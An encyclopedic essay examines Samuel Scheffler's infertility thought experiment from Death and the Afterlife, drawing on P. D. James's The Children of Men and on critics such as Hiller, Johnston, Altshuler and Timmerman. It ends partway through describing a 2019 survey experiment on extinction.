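# Samuel Scheffler's infertility scenario and P. D. James's The Children of Men

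## The novel and Scheffler's thought experiment

The infertility scenario is a thought experiment in moral philosophy in which everyone now alive lives out a normal life, but no one else will ever be born. Samuel Scheffler, who teaches philosophy and law at New York University, took the premise from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992). In *The Afterlife* (2012), two Tanner Lectures on Human Values he gave at Berkeley, he asked how people would live if they knew they were in this situation. He answered that they would lose confidence in much of what they now care about, even though none of them would die early. He published the lectures as a book, *Death and the Afterlife*, in 2013, adding a third lecture, on immortality.

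Scheffler admits that the word "afterlife" is a bit of a tease, since he thinks that death is the end of a person. He means only that other people will go on living after he has died, which he takes for granted. This is usually called the collective afterlife, to distinguish it from heaven. He holds that it matters to people in its own right, and that many other things matter to them only if they are confident that others will live on.

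For Scheffler, valuing something takes more than believing that it is valuable. A person can believe that chess is a fine thing and not care how any game turns out. Someone who values chess shares that belief, but is also open to a range of emotions about how chess fares, feels that those emotions are deserved, and treats facts about chess as reasons to act. Since valuing has several parts, a person could presumably lose it in stages, with the excitement fading before the belief.

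The other term is "we", by which Scheffler means himself and whoever shares his attitudes, however many there are. When he writes about what we would feel and what matters to us, he does not claim that everybody feels this way. He also limits the claim, at the start, to people who do not expect to survive their own deaths.

Scheffler begins with a thought experiment he calls the doomsday scenario. In it, you will live a normal life span, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. He concedes that people's guesses about how they would react may be unreliable and that nobody can check them. He then turns to the infertility scenario, which he draws from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*.

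### James's England

James begins her story on New Year's Day 2021, with the death of the youngest person on earth, a man of twenty-five killed in a pub brawl in Buenos Aires. Theo Faron, an Oxford historian, hears the news on the radio and starts a diary that day, his fiftieth birthday. No child has been born since 1995, which people call Year Omega. At first governments treated the infertility as a disease and spied on one another in the race for a cure. The world gave up hope only when the children of 1995 reached sexual maturity and none of the males could produce fertile sperm.

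That was in 2008, and the suicides increased. Theo writes that those who lived gave way to an "almost universal negativism", which the French named *ennui universel*. He describes it as an illness whose known symptoms include lassitude, depression, a vague malaise and a constant headache. He has fought it with books, music, food, wine and nature, though he now rarely feels pleasure. Interest in sex has waned too. The state runs pornography shops to revive it, partly because the species could not recover if fertility returned but people had stopped having sex.

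Theo's cousin Xan Lyppiatt, the Warden of England, is responsible for the shops and rules by decree with a small council. He promises freedom from fear, want and boredom, and most people ask for no more. Parliament meets for a month each year and passes no laws. The courts send violent criminals and repeat burglars to the Isle of Man, where there are no guards or government. Foreign workers, known as Sojourners, do the dirty jobs until they are sixty, when the state sends them home. The old drown in groups at a ceremony called the Quietus. Taking part is officially voluntary, but at one Quietus Theo sees a soldier club a woman who has jumped off the jetty and is struggling ashore.

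James's most inventive details concern the absence of children. Councils have grassed over the playgrounds, and at Evensong in Magdalen College chapel the congregation listens to a recording of boys' voices. For years, women have pushed dolls in prams. Theo watches a well-dressed stranger admire one of these dolls, then seize it by the legs and smash it against a wall while its owner screams as if bereaved. Outside a country church he meets a christening party carrying two kittens in lace-trimmed robes. Yet much of ordinary life goes on. Golf is the national game, people fuss over their health, and Theo takes care over his salad dressing.

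The plot starts when Julian, one of five dissidents who call themselves the Five Fishes, asks Theo to plead for reforms with his cousin Xan, the Warden. She turns out to be pregnant. The rest of the book follows the attempt to keep her and the baby away from him, and ends with the birth of a boy and Xan's death. Scheffler sets aside this central plotline, "with its overtones of Christian allegory", and keeps the picture of life before anyone knows of a pregnancy. His scenario requires only the infertility and includes no dictator or Quietus.

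Alfonso Cuarón's film *Children of Men* (2006) keeps the novel's premise but changes much of the story. Cuarón moved it to 2027, made the pregnant woman a refugee, and used the country's decline to show how a frightened government treats foreigners. Scheffler mentions both the film and the book, but takes nearly all the detail he relies on from the book.

### The afterlife conjecture

Scheffler finds it plausible that an infertile world would be full of apathy and despair, and that its institutions and physical surroundings would decay. His argument needs only the weaker assumption that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many kinds of activity, no longer see reason to engage in many familiar pursuits, and become emotionally detached from many of them. He calls this assumption the afterlife conjecture.

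Belief, reasons and emotion are also the main components of valuing, so the conjecture amounts to the claim that people would stop valuing many of the things they value now. Because the claim covers many things and not all, a character who still enjoys his claret does not refute it. Scheffler says that he does not need to settle exactly which activities would suffer.

Scheffler does not prove it either. He finds it plausible, hopes his audience will too, and then stipulates that it is true, so whatever he derives from it holds only if the stipulation does. A Jewish Chronicle profile reports that he has spoken to so many audiences that he has empirical evidence for his hunch that most people would regard the imminent end of humanity as a catastrophe. This gives the stipulation only limited support, because it records what people in lecture halls predict about themselves, and because someone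 can think the end of humanity a catastrophe and still expect to go to work the next morning with enthusiasm.

### How far the novel supports him

Scheffler grants that James and Cuarón have no special authority beyond having thought seriously about the subject and wanting audiences to find the result believable. That seems about right. A novelist can make her characters as miserable as she likes, so their misery is not evidence in the way a survey would be. But a reader can check whether the misery makes sense and whether it has the source Scheffler assigns to it. The book fits his account of that source less well than the passages he quotes suggest.

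In his first diary entry Theo writes that people are demoralised "less by the impending end of our species" than by their failure to discover the cause. He says science had been their god, and it could not even explain the infertility. If Theo is right, a full explanation without a cure would have spared people much of the gloom, and the afterlife conjecture gives no reason to expect that. But the dates in the same entry are evidence against his view. By 2008 scientists had been failing to explain the infertility for more than a decade, and the suicides rose that year, when tests on the last generation showed that the end was certain. This evidence is unclear, though, because Theo adds that the suicides were mostly middle-aged people, who would have to carry the burden of an ageing society.

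Avram Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, presses this suspicion that self-interest explains much of the collapse. He says that people in the novel hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them, and that this is one of the origins of the breakdown. Theo's old tutor, Jasper Palmer-Smith, has indeed retreated to the country with tinned food, drugs, matches and strong locks, and thousands of others made the same plan. But Theo says they made it in the early years, when "the great fear was of a total breakdown of order". In that passage, at least, people hoard because they expect a collapse, and Theo does not say that the hoarding caused one.

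Jasper poses another problem for Scheffler, because the end of the species does not particularly worry him. He says that the planet is doomed in any case, and that meanwhile he will be spared the noise of the young. A palaeontologist at Theo's college is just as calm, on the grounds that nearly every form of life that ever existed is now extinct. The exceptions that Scheffler quotes from the novel are people protected by egotism or a lack of imagination. Jasper may be an egotist, but the palaeontologist's fault, if he has one, is that he imagines too long a span of time.

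Hiller also observes that in the film the factions keep fighting after a child is born, which suggests to him that the lack of future generations was not the core reason for the breakdown. This is less persuasive. One baby does not give humanity a future, and a society that has been breaking down for years would be unlikely to recover in an afternoon. Cuarón does have the soldiers hold their fire while the mother carries her child past them, though the shooting then resumes. Hiller does not rely on these readings of the book and the film, and his main objection to Scheffler is a separate one about the logic of the argument.

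A writer in The Philosophers' Magazine focuses on Theo, the novel's hero, instead. On this reading, he is bored, numb and unloving before the infertility and stays that way after it. He changes only because he falls in love, and it could have been with anyone. The novel's message would then be that love creates meaning, which is not what Scheffler wants from it.

The novel supports much of this. Theo ran over and killed his baby daughter in 1994, shortly before Omega, and he writes that his wife was right to think he cared less because he loved less. The article goes too far in calling him "fairly indifferent" to the death, since he also records horror and guilt. He traces his dread of being needed to his father's death, when he was twelve. His feeling for Julian overcomes him in the covered market in Oxford, well before he hears of any pregnancy. When a messenger tells him that Julian needs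 him, he leaves his dinner uneaten and goes, still not knowing that she is pregnant.

But love does not revive Theo at once. After the meeting in the market he decides that fifty is no age for such turbulence, "particularly not on this doomed and joyless planet", and he spends the next six months touring the cities of Europe without pleasure. He learns about the child soon after he answers the summons, and from then on love and the prospect of a human future arrive together, so James never shows what love alone could have done. In any case, Scheffler quotes Theo largely for his account of how other people behave, which can be accurate even if Theo is cold. The suicides happen regardless of what Theo was like in 1994. Scheffler also expects friendship and other close relationships to keep much of their importance in an infertile world, so Theo's falling in love is consistent with his view.

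The article in The Philosophers' Magazine ends with the suggestion that perhaps all you need for things to matter is love. In The Children of Men, James had already given the line "all you need is love" to Rosie McClure, a television evangelist whom Theo, the protagonist, cannot stand. Rosie plays the Beatles song before her rallies and makes a lot of money from the collections.

Better support for the afterlife conjecture comes from what James's characters say and think about politics. One of Xan's ministers tells Theo that a man without hope of a future "becomes a beast", and that people everywhere have stopped caring for the planet, but he has a motive for saying this because he is defending a dictatorship. Theo has no such motive. When he finds the Five Fishes' leaflet on his doormat, he thinks its demands for an election, rights for the Sojourners and an end to the Quietus are reasonable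 and humane. He also thinks it makes sense to struggle and perhaps die for a more just society, "but not in a world with no future", and he tears up the leaflet and flushes it down the lavatory. This is very nearly what Scheffler predicts, since Theo still has some sympathy with the cause but can no longer see a reason to act on it.

Julian thinks it would be worth the struggle to save even one Sojourner from ill-treatment. Scheffler could reply that she is a Christian, as is Luke, the priest in the group, and that his "we" covers only people who expect nothing after death. That reply does not apply to Miriam, a former midwife and another of the group's five members, who is not a Christian. She joined because the security police killed her brother, and the approaching end of the human race has not made his death matter any less to her.

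## How the infertility scenario differs from the doomsday scenario

In the doomsday scenario, an asteroid suddenly kills everyone still alive thirty days after your death, including the people you love, and in most cases they die too young. Scheffler points out that this would horrify people even if the asteroid killed only their own friends and relations and spared everyone else. Someone's dismay at the scenario is therefore poor evidence that she cares about humanity, since she may only be grieving in advance for her children.

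Unlike the doomsday scenario, James's infertility scenario cuts nobody's life short, and the only people missing are those who are never born. If the prospect still horrifies us, the reason cannot be that our loved ones would die early. Scheffler allows that we might still worry that the lives of people already alive would go worse because nobody comes after them.

To make the two scenarios easier to compare, Travis Timmerman assumes in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* that people in the doomsday scenario keep their obligations and that the economy does not collapse, since everyone already knows that violent chaos would be bad. He also specifies that no sentient life outlasts the last human being in the infertility scenario. Without that condition, the scenarios differ in odd ways. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Roman Altshuler gives the example of protecting the African rhino from human beings.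 The asteroid would make this pointless, but in an infertile world it might become more urgent, because the rhinos would need protection only until the last humans died.

People's attachments to particular groups matter in the infertility scenario, as they do in the doomsday scenario. As Scheffler admits, many communities and traditions would die out sooner than they otherwise would, and this would distress the people who belong to them. A Welsh speaker might be distressed mainly by the end of Welsh. Scheffler thinks it evident that the end of humanity itself would also have a powerful effect, but his scenario cannot separate the two effects, because every group ends when humanity does. They would be easier to separate in a case he mentions in a footnote, in which a freak solar event sterilises half the world's population. The columnist David Brooks imagined this case in 2009. Whole peoples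 could then die out while humanity carried on, and if they despaired as much as James's characters do, we would have reason to think that the loss of their own group was enough to explain their despair.

In another footnote, Scheffler considers whether it would console us if a new species of nonhuman persons appeared just as we disappeared. He thinks it might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem as good as our own survival.

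The infertility scenario removes one personal grief but adds another, because nobody can have a child. Timmerman notes that prospective parents lose an experience that the doomsday scenario leaves open to them. A woman who had always wanted children could despair about her own life and hardly think about the species. That loss would not explain despair in people who have finished having children or never wanted any.

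### Compared with ordinary death

Scheffler compares the infertility scenario with the present. Everyone alive today will be dead before very long, yet, as he observes, world leaders hold no crisis meetings about it and nobody lists it among the world's major problems. In the infertility scenario, everyone now alive dies at the same age as they otherwise would, and the only intended difference is that no one new is born. If the afterlife conjecture is true, this difference would destroy much of the confidence that ordinary mortality leaves intact. Scheffler infers that, in certain "functional and motivational respects", the arrival of people we do not know matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love.

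Scheffler rejects the suggestion that people accept death because they can do nothing about it, since people in an infertile world also know that nothing can be done, and they despair anyway. This is a good reply if one already grants the conjecture, and it fits James's story, in which suicides increase when the last hope of a cure goes. But Hiller says that death causes no mass hysteria because we learn young that we will die, have all our lives to get used to it, and have no particular day on which to panic. He adds that nearly every death leaves somebody grieving, and that some campaigners for longer lives call human death a catastrophe.

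One objection is that people in the infertile world are reacting to disappointed expectations, since most of them grew up thinking that humanity would last. Scheffler agrees that the change would hit them hard, just as it would hit us if we had grown up believing ourselves immortal and learned the truth in middle age. But he finds it at least as plausible that people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence from the start. This is the weakest of his replies, because it only sets one guess against another. Children who grew up with the knowledge might learn to care about things that can be finished in a lifetime, and nobody knows how well they would manage.

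Altshuler goes much further, and thinks people who lose humanity's future should be compared to a race of immortals who suddenly learn that they will die. Immortals might have projects that take millennia, such as documenting the extinction of every star, and would probably be devastated by the news. We can pursue our own projects knowing that we will die because we took them up as mortals, and many of them consist of starting or continuing something that others can carry on. On this view, we are calm about death because we have adapted to it, so our calm doesn't show how much our survival matters to us.

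Mark Johnston makes a similar point about love in his review of Scheffler's book for Boston Review. He argues that we care for people knowing they will die after a life of the usual length, but we don't think of the species as having any familiar limit. The end of humanity would therefore shock us differently from a grandmother's death at ninety, but this would not make strangers more important than grandmothers. Johnston and Altshuler seem to be right that the comparison cannot show which loss matters more. It may still be true that people as they now are can carry on in the face of their own deaths but could not carry on in the same way without a human future.

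Someone might also say that infertility is a catastrophe because, unlike ordinary death, it ends society. Scheffler answers that this only redescribes the case. No living person dies any sooner, so "the end of society" here means that no new people arrive. This seems correct but incomplete, because the living also depend on society for food and hospitals.

That dependence is the basis of the most practical objection he considers. The youngest people would grow old with nobody to nurse them or produce anything for them. Knowing this, they might do less for their elders, who might do less for theirs, until everyone was worse off. Scheffler grants that the objection has some merit. He then supposes that caregiver robots could keep the last generation comfortable, and finds it incredible that people would in that case face the end of humanity as calmly as they face their own deaths. (When he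 first wrote this he thought such robots were pure science fiction, and he then came across news reports about robotic nurses.)

Scheffler can fairly stipulate the robots, and many readers will share his reaction. But the novel doesn't support him here, because James's characters have no guarantee of care and the old among them face the Quietus. Robots also wouldn't remove every selfish reason for dismay, since an old teacher supplied with meals and medicine would still have no pupils.

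Michael Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, suggests a source of distress that Scheffler doesn't list: sympathy for the last generation, whoever they turn out to be. They would see their projects fail and their loved ones die, and would think constantly about their own deaths. This explains our distress well in the doomsday scenario, where people lose years of life. In the infertility scenario nobody does, so much of our sympathy would be for the failure of their projects. We would still need to explain why they mind so much about results they wouldn't have lived to see anyway.

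Timmerman suggests more simply that people might be sad because the world will contain less good than they had reason to expect, even if nobody is worse off. This is a reasonable explanation of sadness, but according to the afterlife conjecture, people would also see less reason to pursue many of their activities. Sadness alone doesn't explain that, since someone can regret that there will be no more concerts after 2090 and still see every reason to practise the cello.

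### Apples and oranges

Hiller's main objection would apply even if Scheffler were right about how everyone would feel. A traveller sets out across a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Suppose that having all the fruit is worth 110 to her, having only the oranges is worth 100, and having none is worth 0, because she dies. If she loses the apples, the value falls by 10, and if she then loses the oranges, it falls by another 100. The oranges therefore seem to be worth ten times as much as the apples.

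But this is only because the apples went first. Either fruit would get her across the desert, so the apples alone might also be worth 100, and if the oranges had gone first, the same reasoning would have made the apples the precious ones. The mistake is to assume that two things together are worth the sum of what each is worth separately.

For Scheffler's argument the apples are an indefinitely long life for everyone now living, and the oranges are future generations. At present we have only the oranges. The people in James's novel have neither. Hiller makes up some values to show how the argument would have to go:

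| What there is | Value of the fruit | Value of the human case |
|---|---|---|
| Apples and oranges, or long life and future generations | 110 | 11,000 |
| Only oranges, or only future generations | 100 | 10,000 |
| Only apples, or only long life for the living | 100 | no value given |
| Neither | 0 | 100 |

On these figures, our mortality lowers the value of the world by 1,000, and infertility then lowers it by a further 9,900. Scheffler's conclusion that future people matter more than our own survival seems to follow only because the third row, for a world in which the living go on indefinitely and no one new is born, is blank. If that world were also worth 10,000, there would be no reason to say that future people matter more.

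Hiller suspects that most people would rate such a world highly. He imagines that humanity has long known it is likely to die out, and that a kind deity then offers a choice between future generations and indefinitely long lives for people already alive. He thinks many people, if not most, would take the long lives. Some might refuse because they expect to get bored, but he says this would not show that they cared more about future people. He does not claim to know what people would choose and would like social scientists to find out.

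One objection is that fruit is replaceable and people are not. Hiller answers that future people are replaceable in a way, because we would not think it a tragedy if a different set of people, equally numerous and happy, came to exist instead. This answer is not very good. It shows that some future people could replace others, but his argument relies on apples being able to substitute for oranges. Still, Scheffler is the one who needs the values to add up, and he gives no reason to think that they do.

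The traveller who has already lost her apples depends on her oranges. Similarly, people who cannot live forever may depend on others living after them, whatever they would have chosen if a deity had asked. Hiller considers this defence but rejects it because Scheffler claims to have found a concern for future people that exceeds our concern for the living. Hiller's objection defeats that claim, but not the more modest claim that mortals rely on a human future in order to go on caring about other things.

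### Necessary conditions and fair tests

Johnston does not think reliance is enough to show importance either. In Boston Review, he argues that if needing something in order to live valuable lives made it matter more than the things we value, the Big Bang would matter more than our families. The Big Bang's importance is derivative, because it comes from being in the background of everything else, and this is quite different from the importance of the people we love.

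Scheffler anticipated a similar objection. He imagines that a mineral deficiency could make people lose confidence in what they do, and agrees that we would not conclude that the mineral matters more to us than our own lives. But he sees two differences between the mineral and the survival of humanity. First, humanity's survival matters to us in its own right, while the mineral does not. Second, we would see humanity's approaching end as a reason why other things mattered less, while a shortage of zinc, say, would simply cause us to lose interest in them.

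Both differences are real, and they show that humanity's future is not just another piece of background, but not that it matters more than our own survival. Scheffler says that it does "because it is a condition of other things mattering to us", which is again the derivative kind of importance. To compare the two properly, he would have to say how much the lives of future strangers matter in their own right, which the thought experiment does not measure. In *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, Thaddeus Metz (2016) tries to defend the conclusion differently. He thinks we can reasonably care more about the fate of an unidentifiable future humanity than about ourselves and our loved ones because we are attached to it, and not because our lives get their meaning from contributing to it.

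Johnston also objects that the test is unfair. We picture the end of humanity in detail, with a whole novel to help us, but consider the deaths of everyone we know only as a consequence of human mortality. He proposes a fairer test in which everyone you care about is in a prison that will be bombed in sixty minutes. You can save them, and they will live out normal lives, but after the last of them dies, a doomsday device will wipe out humanity.

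Johnston thinks even this case is not quite adequate, because future people would so outnumber your friends that a little general benevolence might decide the choice. So he makes your friends a tribe that comprises half the human race and has become infertile. If the tribe is destroyed now, the other half will restore the population in about four generations and humanity will last three more. If you save the tribe, humanity will end a few generations after its members have died. Johnston does not know which he would choose, and he suspects that people's answers partly reflect a wish to look good.

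The complaint about vividness is fair, but the prison brings back the sudden, early deaths that the infertility scenario was designed to remove. A closer comparison would be to imagine our friends dying one by one at the usual ages and ask whether the thought took away our interest in our work. For most people it probably would not, which gives Scheffler some support, although Altshuler's point about adaptation would still apply.

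Scheffler offers his own choice between dying sooner, with humanity surviving long after you, and living longer as the only human left on earth. He would choose the earlier death without hesitation, but he explains that this is mostly because a world without other people would hold almost nothing of value for him. He would rather everybody died, himself included, than live on alone. Niko Kolodny, the philosopher who edited the book, suggested a variant without the loneliness, in which choosing the longer life means that you live to old age and humanity dies when you do. Anyone who still chose to die sooner would have to be moved by something other than fear of being alone. That motive might just be the benevolence that Johnston worries about, since one person is giving up some years for the sake of everybody else.

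### Egoism

Scheffler first presents his conclusion as a discovery about the limits of our egoism. Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, two philosophers whose comments appear in the book, think this description is wrong. As Johnston reports their objection, if the end of humanity would make it impossible for me to value my own life and work, I have a selfish reason to hope it does not happen.

In his second lecture Scheffler had largely conceded this. He distinguishes the claim that we are more strongly motivated to protect humanity than ourselves from the claim that we depend more on its survival than on our own, and says his argument supports the second. He thinks that if this surprises us, it is mainly because we thought we were more self-sufficient than we are, not because we had overlooked our altruism. According to Johnston, Scheffler replies to Wolf and Frankfurt that it matters little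 whether we use the word "egoism". This is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal, because someone can depend on future people in this way without being especially kind to them, as a shopkeeper can depend on his customers.

Frankfurt also doubts that the desire for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler implies. According to a review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Frankfurt suggests that we may have this desire simply because of natural selection. But a desire that evolved this way could still be altruistic. Scheffler makes a similar point about the wish for descendants when he says that explaining parental love by evolution would not show that it isn't really love.

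Altshuler has a more interesting reason for suspicion. People want to leave traces of themselves, such as books, children or the memory of something they did, and somebody has to notice these traces. He borrows Derek Parfit's idea that survival is a matter of degree, so that a person partly survives in the later thoughts and actions she influences. In that case, the wish for humanity to go on is largely a wish for one's own survival. He does not say that it is nothing else, which would be hard to believe, since many people who expect to leave no trace would presumably still be horrified by universal infertility.

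Hiller takes up the question with an old story about Abraham Lincoln, who stopped his coach to rescue some struggling pigs and then said he had done it for his own peace of mind. The usual reply is that the pigs would not have disturbed his peace of mind unless he already cared about them. Hiller says we need to know more, because if Lincoln would happily have taken a pill to stop minding about pigs, it is doubtful that he really valued them. Scheffler has a similar test for the infertile world, a drug that would make people falsely believe that humanity had a future. He thinks we would not consider this as good as a real future. If he is right, we want more than our own peace of mind, but his view is also a guess about what people would say.

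Scheffler hopes that people who recognised how much they depend on future generations would be more determined to deal with climate change and nuclear proliferation. Johnston points out that such a self-regarding reason might extend only a few generations ahead, since perhaps only the imminent end of humanity threatens our confidence. From that point of view, even horrible global warming could be acceptable if it came late enough.

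## Why research, art and tradition would lose value

Scheffler gives several explanations of how the approaching end of humanity would undermine people's activities, some much stronger than others. The easiest to accept is that people could no longer reach the goals of some projects. His main example is the search for a cure for cancer.

### Research with distant results

Cancer research could lose value in the infertility scenario for two reasons. First, today's best work may be only a step towards a cure that somebody else finds much later. Second, a cure is valuable because it prevents suffering and death among large numbers of people over a long period, so even one discovered tomorrow would be worth less if there were soon no patients. Scheffler thinks either feature is enough to put a project's value at risk. He finds at least one of them in much of science and medicine, a good deal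 of political activism, and many efforts to reform institutions or protect the environment.

Scheffler first makes this argument about the doomsday scenario, where the time left depends on how long you live. A researcher of seventy-five might have ten years and a month. In the infertility scenario, the time left is much longer because it depends on how long the youngest people live. Suppose the youngest person is 25 and human life will last about 70 more years. A cure that takes 20 years to find would still help patients for 50 years, but one that takes 90 years would help nobody.

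These figures are roughly right. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) projects that if births had stopped worldwide in 2024, the last person would die 109 years later. When the youngest people were 25, about 84 of those years would remain. But the projection relies on recent survival rates, which would presumably fall once everyone was too old to work in hospitals.

Forty years into the illustration everyone, including the researchers, is at least 65, so a project that needed 50 years of laboratory work would probably stop long before the last patient died. Until then there would be plenty of patients, since cancer is largely a disease of the old, and some oncologists might feel more needed than before. Infertility would therefore ruin slow research but leave quick research much of its value, a narrower effect than the doomsday version suggests. A few projects, such as protecting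 Altshuler's rhinos, might even become more worthwhile, because they avoid both of the problems that affect cancer research.

Scheffler agrees that it may seem trivial to say people would give up on goals they could not reach. He finds it surprising how happily they now pursue goals that they do not expect anyone to reach until after their own deaths. A cancer researcher of sixty may well expect to die before a cure is found, but she goes to the laboratory anyway. She would stop if she thought nobody would ever benefit.

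*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds a similar contrast in an economic model. The risk of human extinction makes people more impatient in every case considered, while the risk of individual death has less effect on those who care about their descendants. Someone who may not live to spend her savings can still leave them to her children. This result follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence of how people behave, but it shows that Scheffler's researcher can reasonably treat her own death and the end of humanity differently when she decides what is worth starting.

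It is less clear how much of ordinary life this would affect. Timmerman calls projects "future oriented" if they mainly aim to benefit people who do not yet exist. He thinks most people have few such projects, because they usually choose their careers and hobbies with living people in mind. A hairdresser in an infertile world would have customers until she retired. Teachers, paediatricians and children's entertainers also work for living people, but Timmerman says they would suffer because their work depends on new children being born.

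### Traditions and their custodians

Scheffler thinks that valuing something almost by definition involves wanting it to last. People cannot look after what they value once they are dead, and traditions partly solve this problem. He defines traditions as practices whose organising purpose is to preserve what people value beyond the lifespan of any one person or generation. Someone who joins a tradition gains the help of many others, including people who will be alive after she dies. She can think of herself as a custodian of values that will one day belong to her successors.

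He adds that this affects how people feel about the future. If they expect it to contain people who share their commitments, or a community they belong to, they can imagine being at home there. He writes that the future then seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers.

In an infertile world, the custodians of a tradition would have nobody to pass it on to. Projects that aim at the survival of a tradition or a people would be certain to fail, so this part of the argument is nearly as strong as the part about slow research. The argument is weaker for activities that a tradition merely makes possible. A woman who trains choristers so that the choir will outlive her would lose her purpose, but a member who enjoys singing on Sundays might still have a reason to come. In James's novel, people still attend Evensong at Magdalen, where recordings supply the boys'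 voices.

Seana Shiffrin, who comments on the lectures in Scheffler's book, accepts much of his conjecture but doubts that a wish to preserve things is the right explanation. According to a summary on the blog ofd-patf (2014), she points out that some valuable things ought to end, and that values change over time without driving anyone to despair. She thinks doomsday dismays us partly because valuable things would disappear "for no reason or for bad reasons", and that we would also lose the human practice of valuing things and acting on reasons, which is more general than any particular project.

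Shiffrin's view explains some cases better than a simple wish for things to last. When a campaign disbands because it has won, its members need not feel that they wasted their time, although something they valued is over. Infertility would end the same campaign before its work was done. If humanity died out because everyone had decided, for good reasons, not to have children, Shiffrin's view suggests that people would despair less than they do in James's England, even though the same traditions would disappear at the same rate.

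Theo complains that science never found the cause of the infertility, whereas Shiffrin's point concerns whether people have a good reason to give up what they valued. If the cause turned out to be a virus, people would know why births had stopped but would still have no such reason.

Shiffrin also cares less than Scheffler does about whether our successors are human. According to the same blog, she would find our extinction less troubling than doomsday if another rational species followed us and "appreciated what we valued and why". She also imagines discovering that aliens made us quite recently and planted false evidence of a long human history. She thinks this would be unsettling, but not nearly as bad as having no future. That seems right for custodians at least, since they could still pass on what they value after learning that its history was false.

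### Art and scholarship

Many artists and scholars have no practical goal that extinction would prevent them from reaching, so Scheffler explains their case differently. He says they work with a real or imagined audience in mind, and people facing the end of humanity would know that audience was about to disappear. He is noticeably less sure here, and says that historians, anthropologists and theoretical physicists would perhaps all carry on as before, but that this is not obvious.

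Harry Frankfurt thinks it fairly obvious that many of these activities would keep their value. In his commentary, which Altshuler quotes, he says that doomsday need not affect "whatever we value for its own sake", since its value to us does not depend entirely on the importance of something else. A painter or composer could find it enormously satisfying to produce a marvellous work, even if nobody would be around to admire it for long.

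Altshuler replies that a person can value a thing without valuing the labour of making more of it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, certain that the sea will submerge the island soon after he dies, before anyone finds it. Altshuler asks whether Frankfurt would still write his response to Scheffler, and suspects that most of us would not, even if we still found the problem interesting. Writing is hard work, and he thinks that much of the satisfaction comes from producing something for other people, whose appreciation is part of what makes it an achievement. An author could try to imagine readers, but would struggle to take them seriously knowing that they would never exist.

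The island is a poor model of the infertile world, though, because it has no readers. Altshuler recognizes that Frankfurt could make this objection, and that the example might show only that we need contemporaries. He replies that we want approval to continue, since otherwise we cannot tell good work from a fad, and that creative work gets some of its value from contributing to a continuing conversation. The point about fads is not very persuasive, because seventy years is long enough to find out whether a novel was a fad. Most novels go out of print much sooner, so for most writers the last generation would supply as many readers as they would ever have had. Those who write for posterity would lose more, and so would anyone still writing in the final decades.

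Timmerman has a neater example, in which the audience stays the same size. Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through the carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still see the sculpture and enjoy it as much as she had expected. If her work now seems less valuable to her, the reason must be something other than a smaller audience, such as that the tradition of sculpture will die out.

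Timmerman thinks Alice would be mistaken to see it that way, though he allows that reasonable people may disagree and is not sure how people in her position would react. The example shows that Scheffler's explanation in terms of audiences cannot cover all art. But it concerns a single work that Alice has already begun. She might happily finish it and still be unsure whether to spend ten years learning to carve marble.

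### Pleasure and understanding

The most speculative part of Scheffler's argument is that even things that seem to need no future, such as food, sex, music and the enjoyment of nature, would lose value. He gets this idea from the novel, where Theo's ennui extends to nearly all of them, and he expects some people to find it implausible. The milder of his two explanations is that the end of humanity would generally depress people, so they would do everything with less enthusiasm.

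The other reason is more philosophical. We think of reading, learning and eating well as parts of a good life, so we have some idea of where they belong in a human life as a whole. Scheffler suggests that this idea may depend on seeing each life as part of a chain of generations. If people knew that the chain was about to end, they might no longer know what a good life was, and they could not assume that an excellent meal or *The Catcher in the Rye* would be as rewarding as before.

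It matters which explanation is correct because people can recover from depression. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Susan Wolf, another commentator, expects that people would be disoriented at first but could eventually "snap out of it". If the trouble lay in their whole conception of a good life, cheering up would not be enough. But Scheffler gives little support for this bolder explanation beyond James's story, and even there people still play golf. It also seems possible to enjoy a peach without any view of human life as a whole.

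### What would still matter

Scheffler allows some exceptions. People in severe pain would want it to stop whether or not humanity had a future. Much of medicine consists of relieving pain in people who are already alive, so this exception is a broad one. A cancer ward would still have a purpose while it had patients, even if cancer research had stopped.

Scheffler thinks friendship might even become more important, as people looked to one another for comfort. He hesitates because friendships usually rest on shared interests. If two people who met through politics or chamber music both lost interest in it, he thinks it would be hard to predict what would happen to their friendship.

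The survival of humanity is an odder exception. People in an infertile world would care very much that humanity had no future, so the importance of its survival to them could not depend on their believing that it would survive.

Games are the case Scheffler discusses at greatest length. The rules of Monopoly make it matter whether you can put a hotel on a square of the board, but everyone knows that this matters only within the game. The news that humanity will die out could not make the hotel pointless, because "it was already pointless". Even so, Scheffler is not certain that people would go on playing, since part of the pleasure of a game is relief from things that really matter, and people who had few such things left might not need the relief. Or they might play more than ever, because a pretence of importance would be better than nothing, much as James's characters dote on dolls and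 kittens.

### Surveys and experiments

All these claims are predictions about how people would behave, and Berel Dov Lerner (2015) notes in his review of the book for Philosophy in Review that Scheffler cites no psychological research for them. Lerner doubts that people would despair, because he thinks they would turn to religion and hope for a miracle. Hiller mentions a large body of psychological research on generativity, a concern for later generations that tends to develop as people age. This research suggests that an infertile world would frustrate something people care about, but it doesn't show whether they would stop caring about everything else.

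No published study seems to have tested the afterlife conjecture directly, by asking people whether they would keep up their work and hobbies in an infertile world. The closest is an experiment in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) on how bad people think extinction would be. One group of British participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Another group compared the same outcomes with sterilisation in place of death. Those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between nobody and 80 per cent being affected, or between 80 per cent and everybody.

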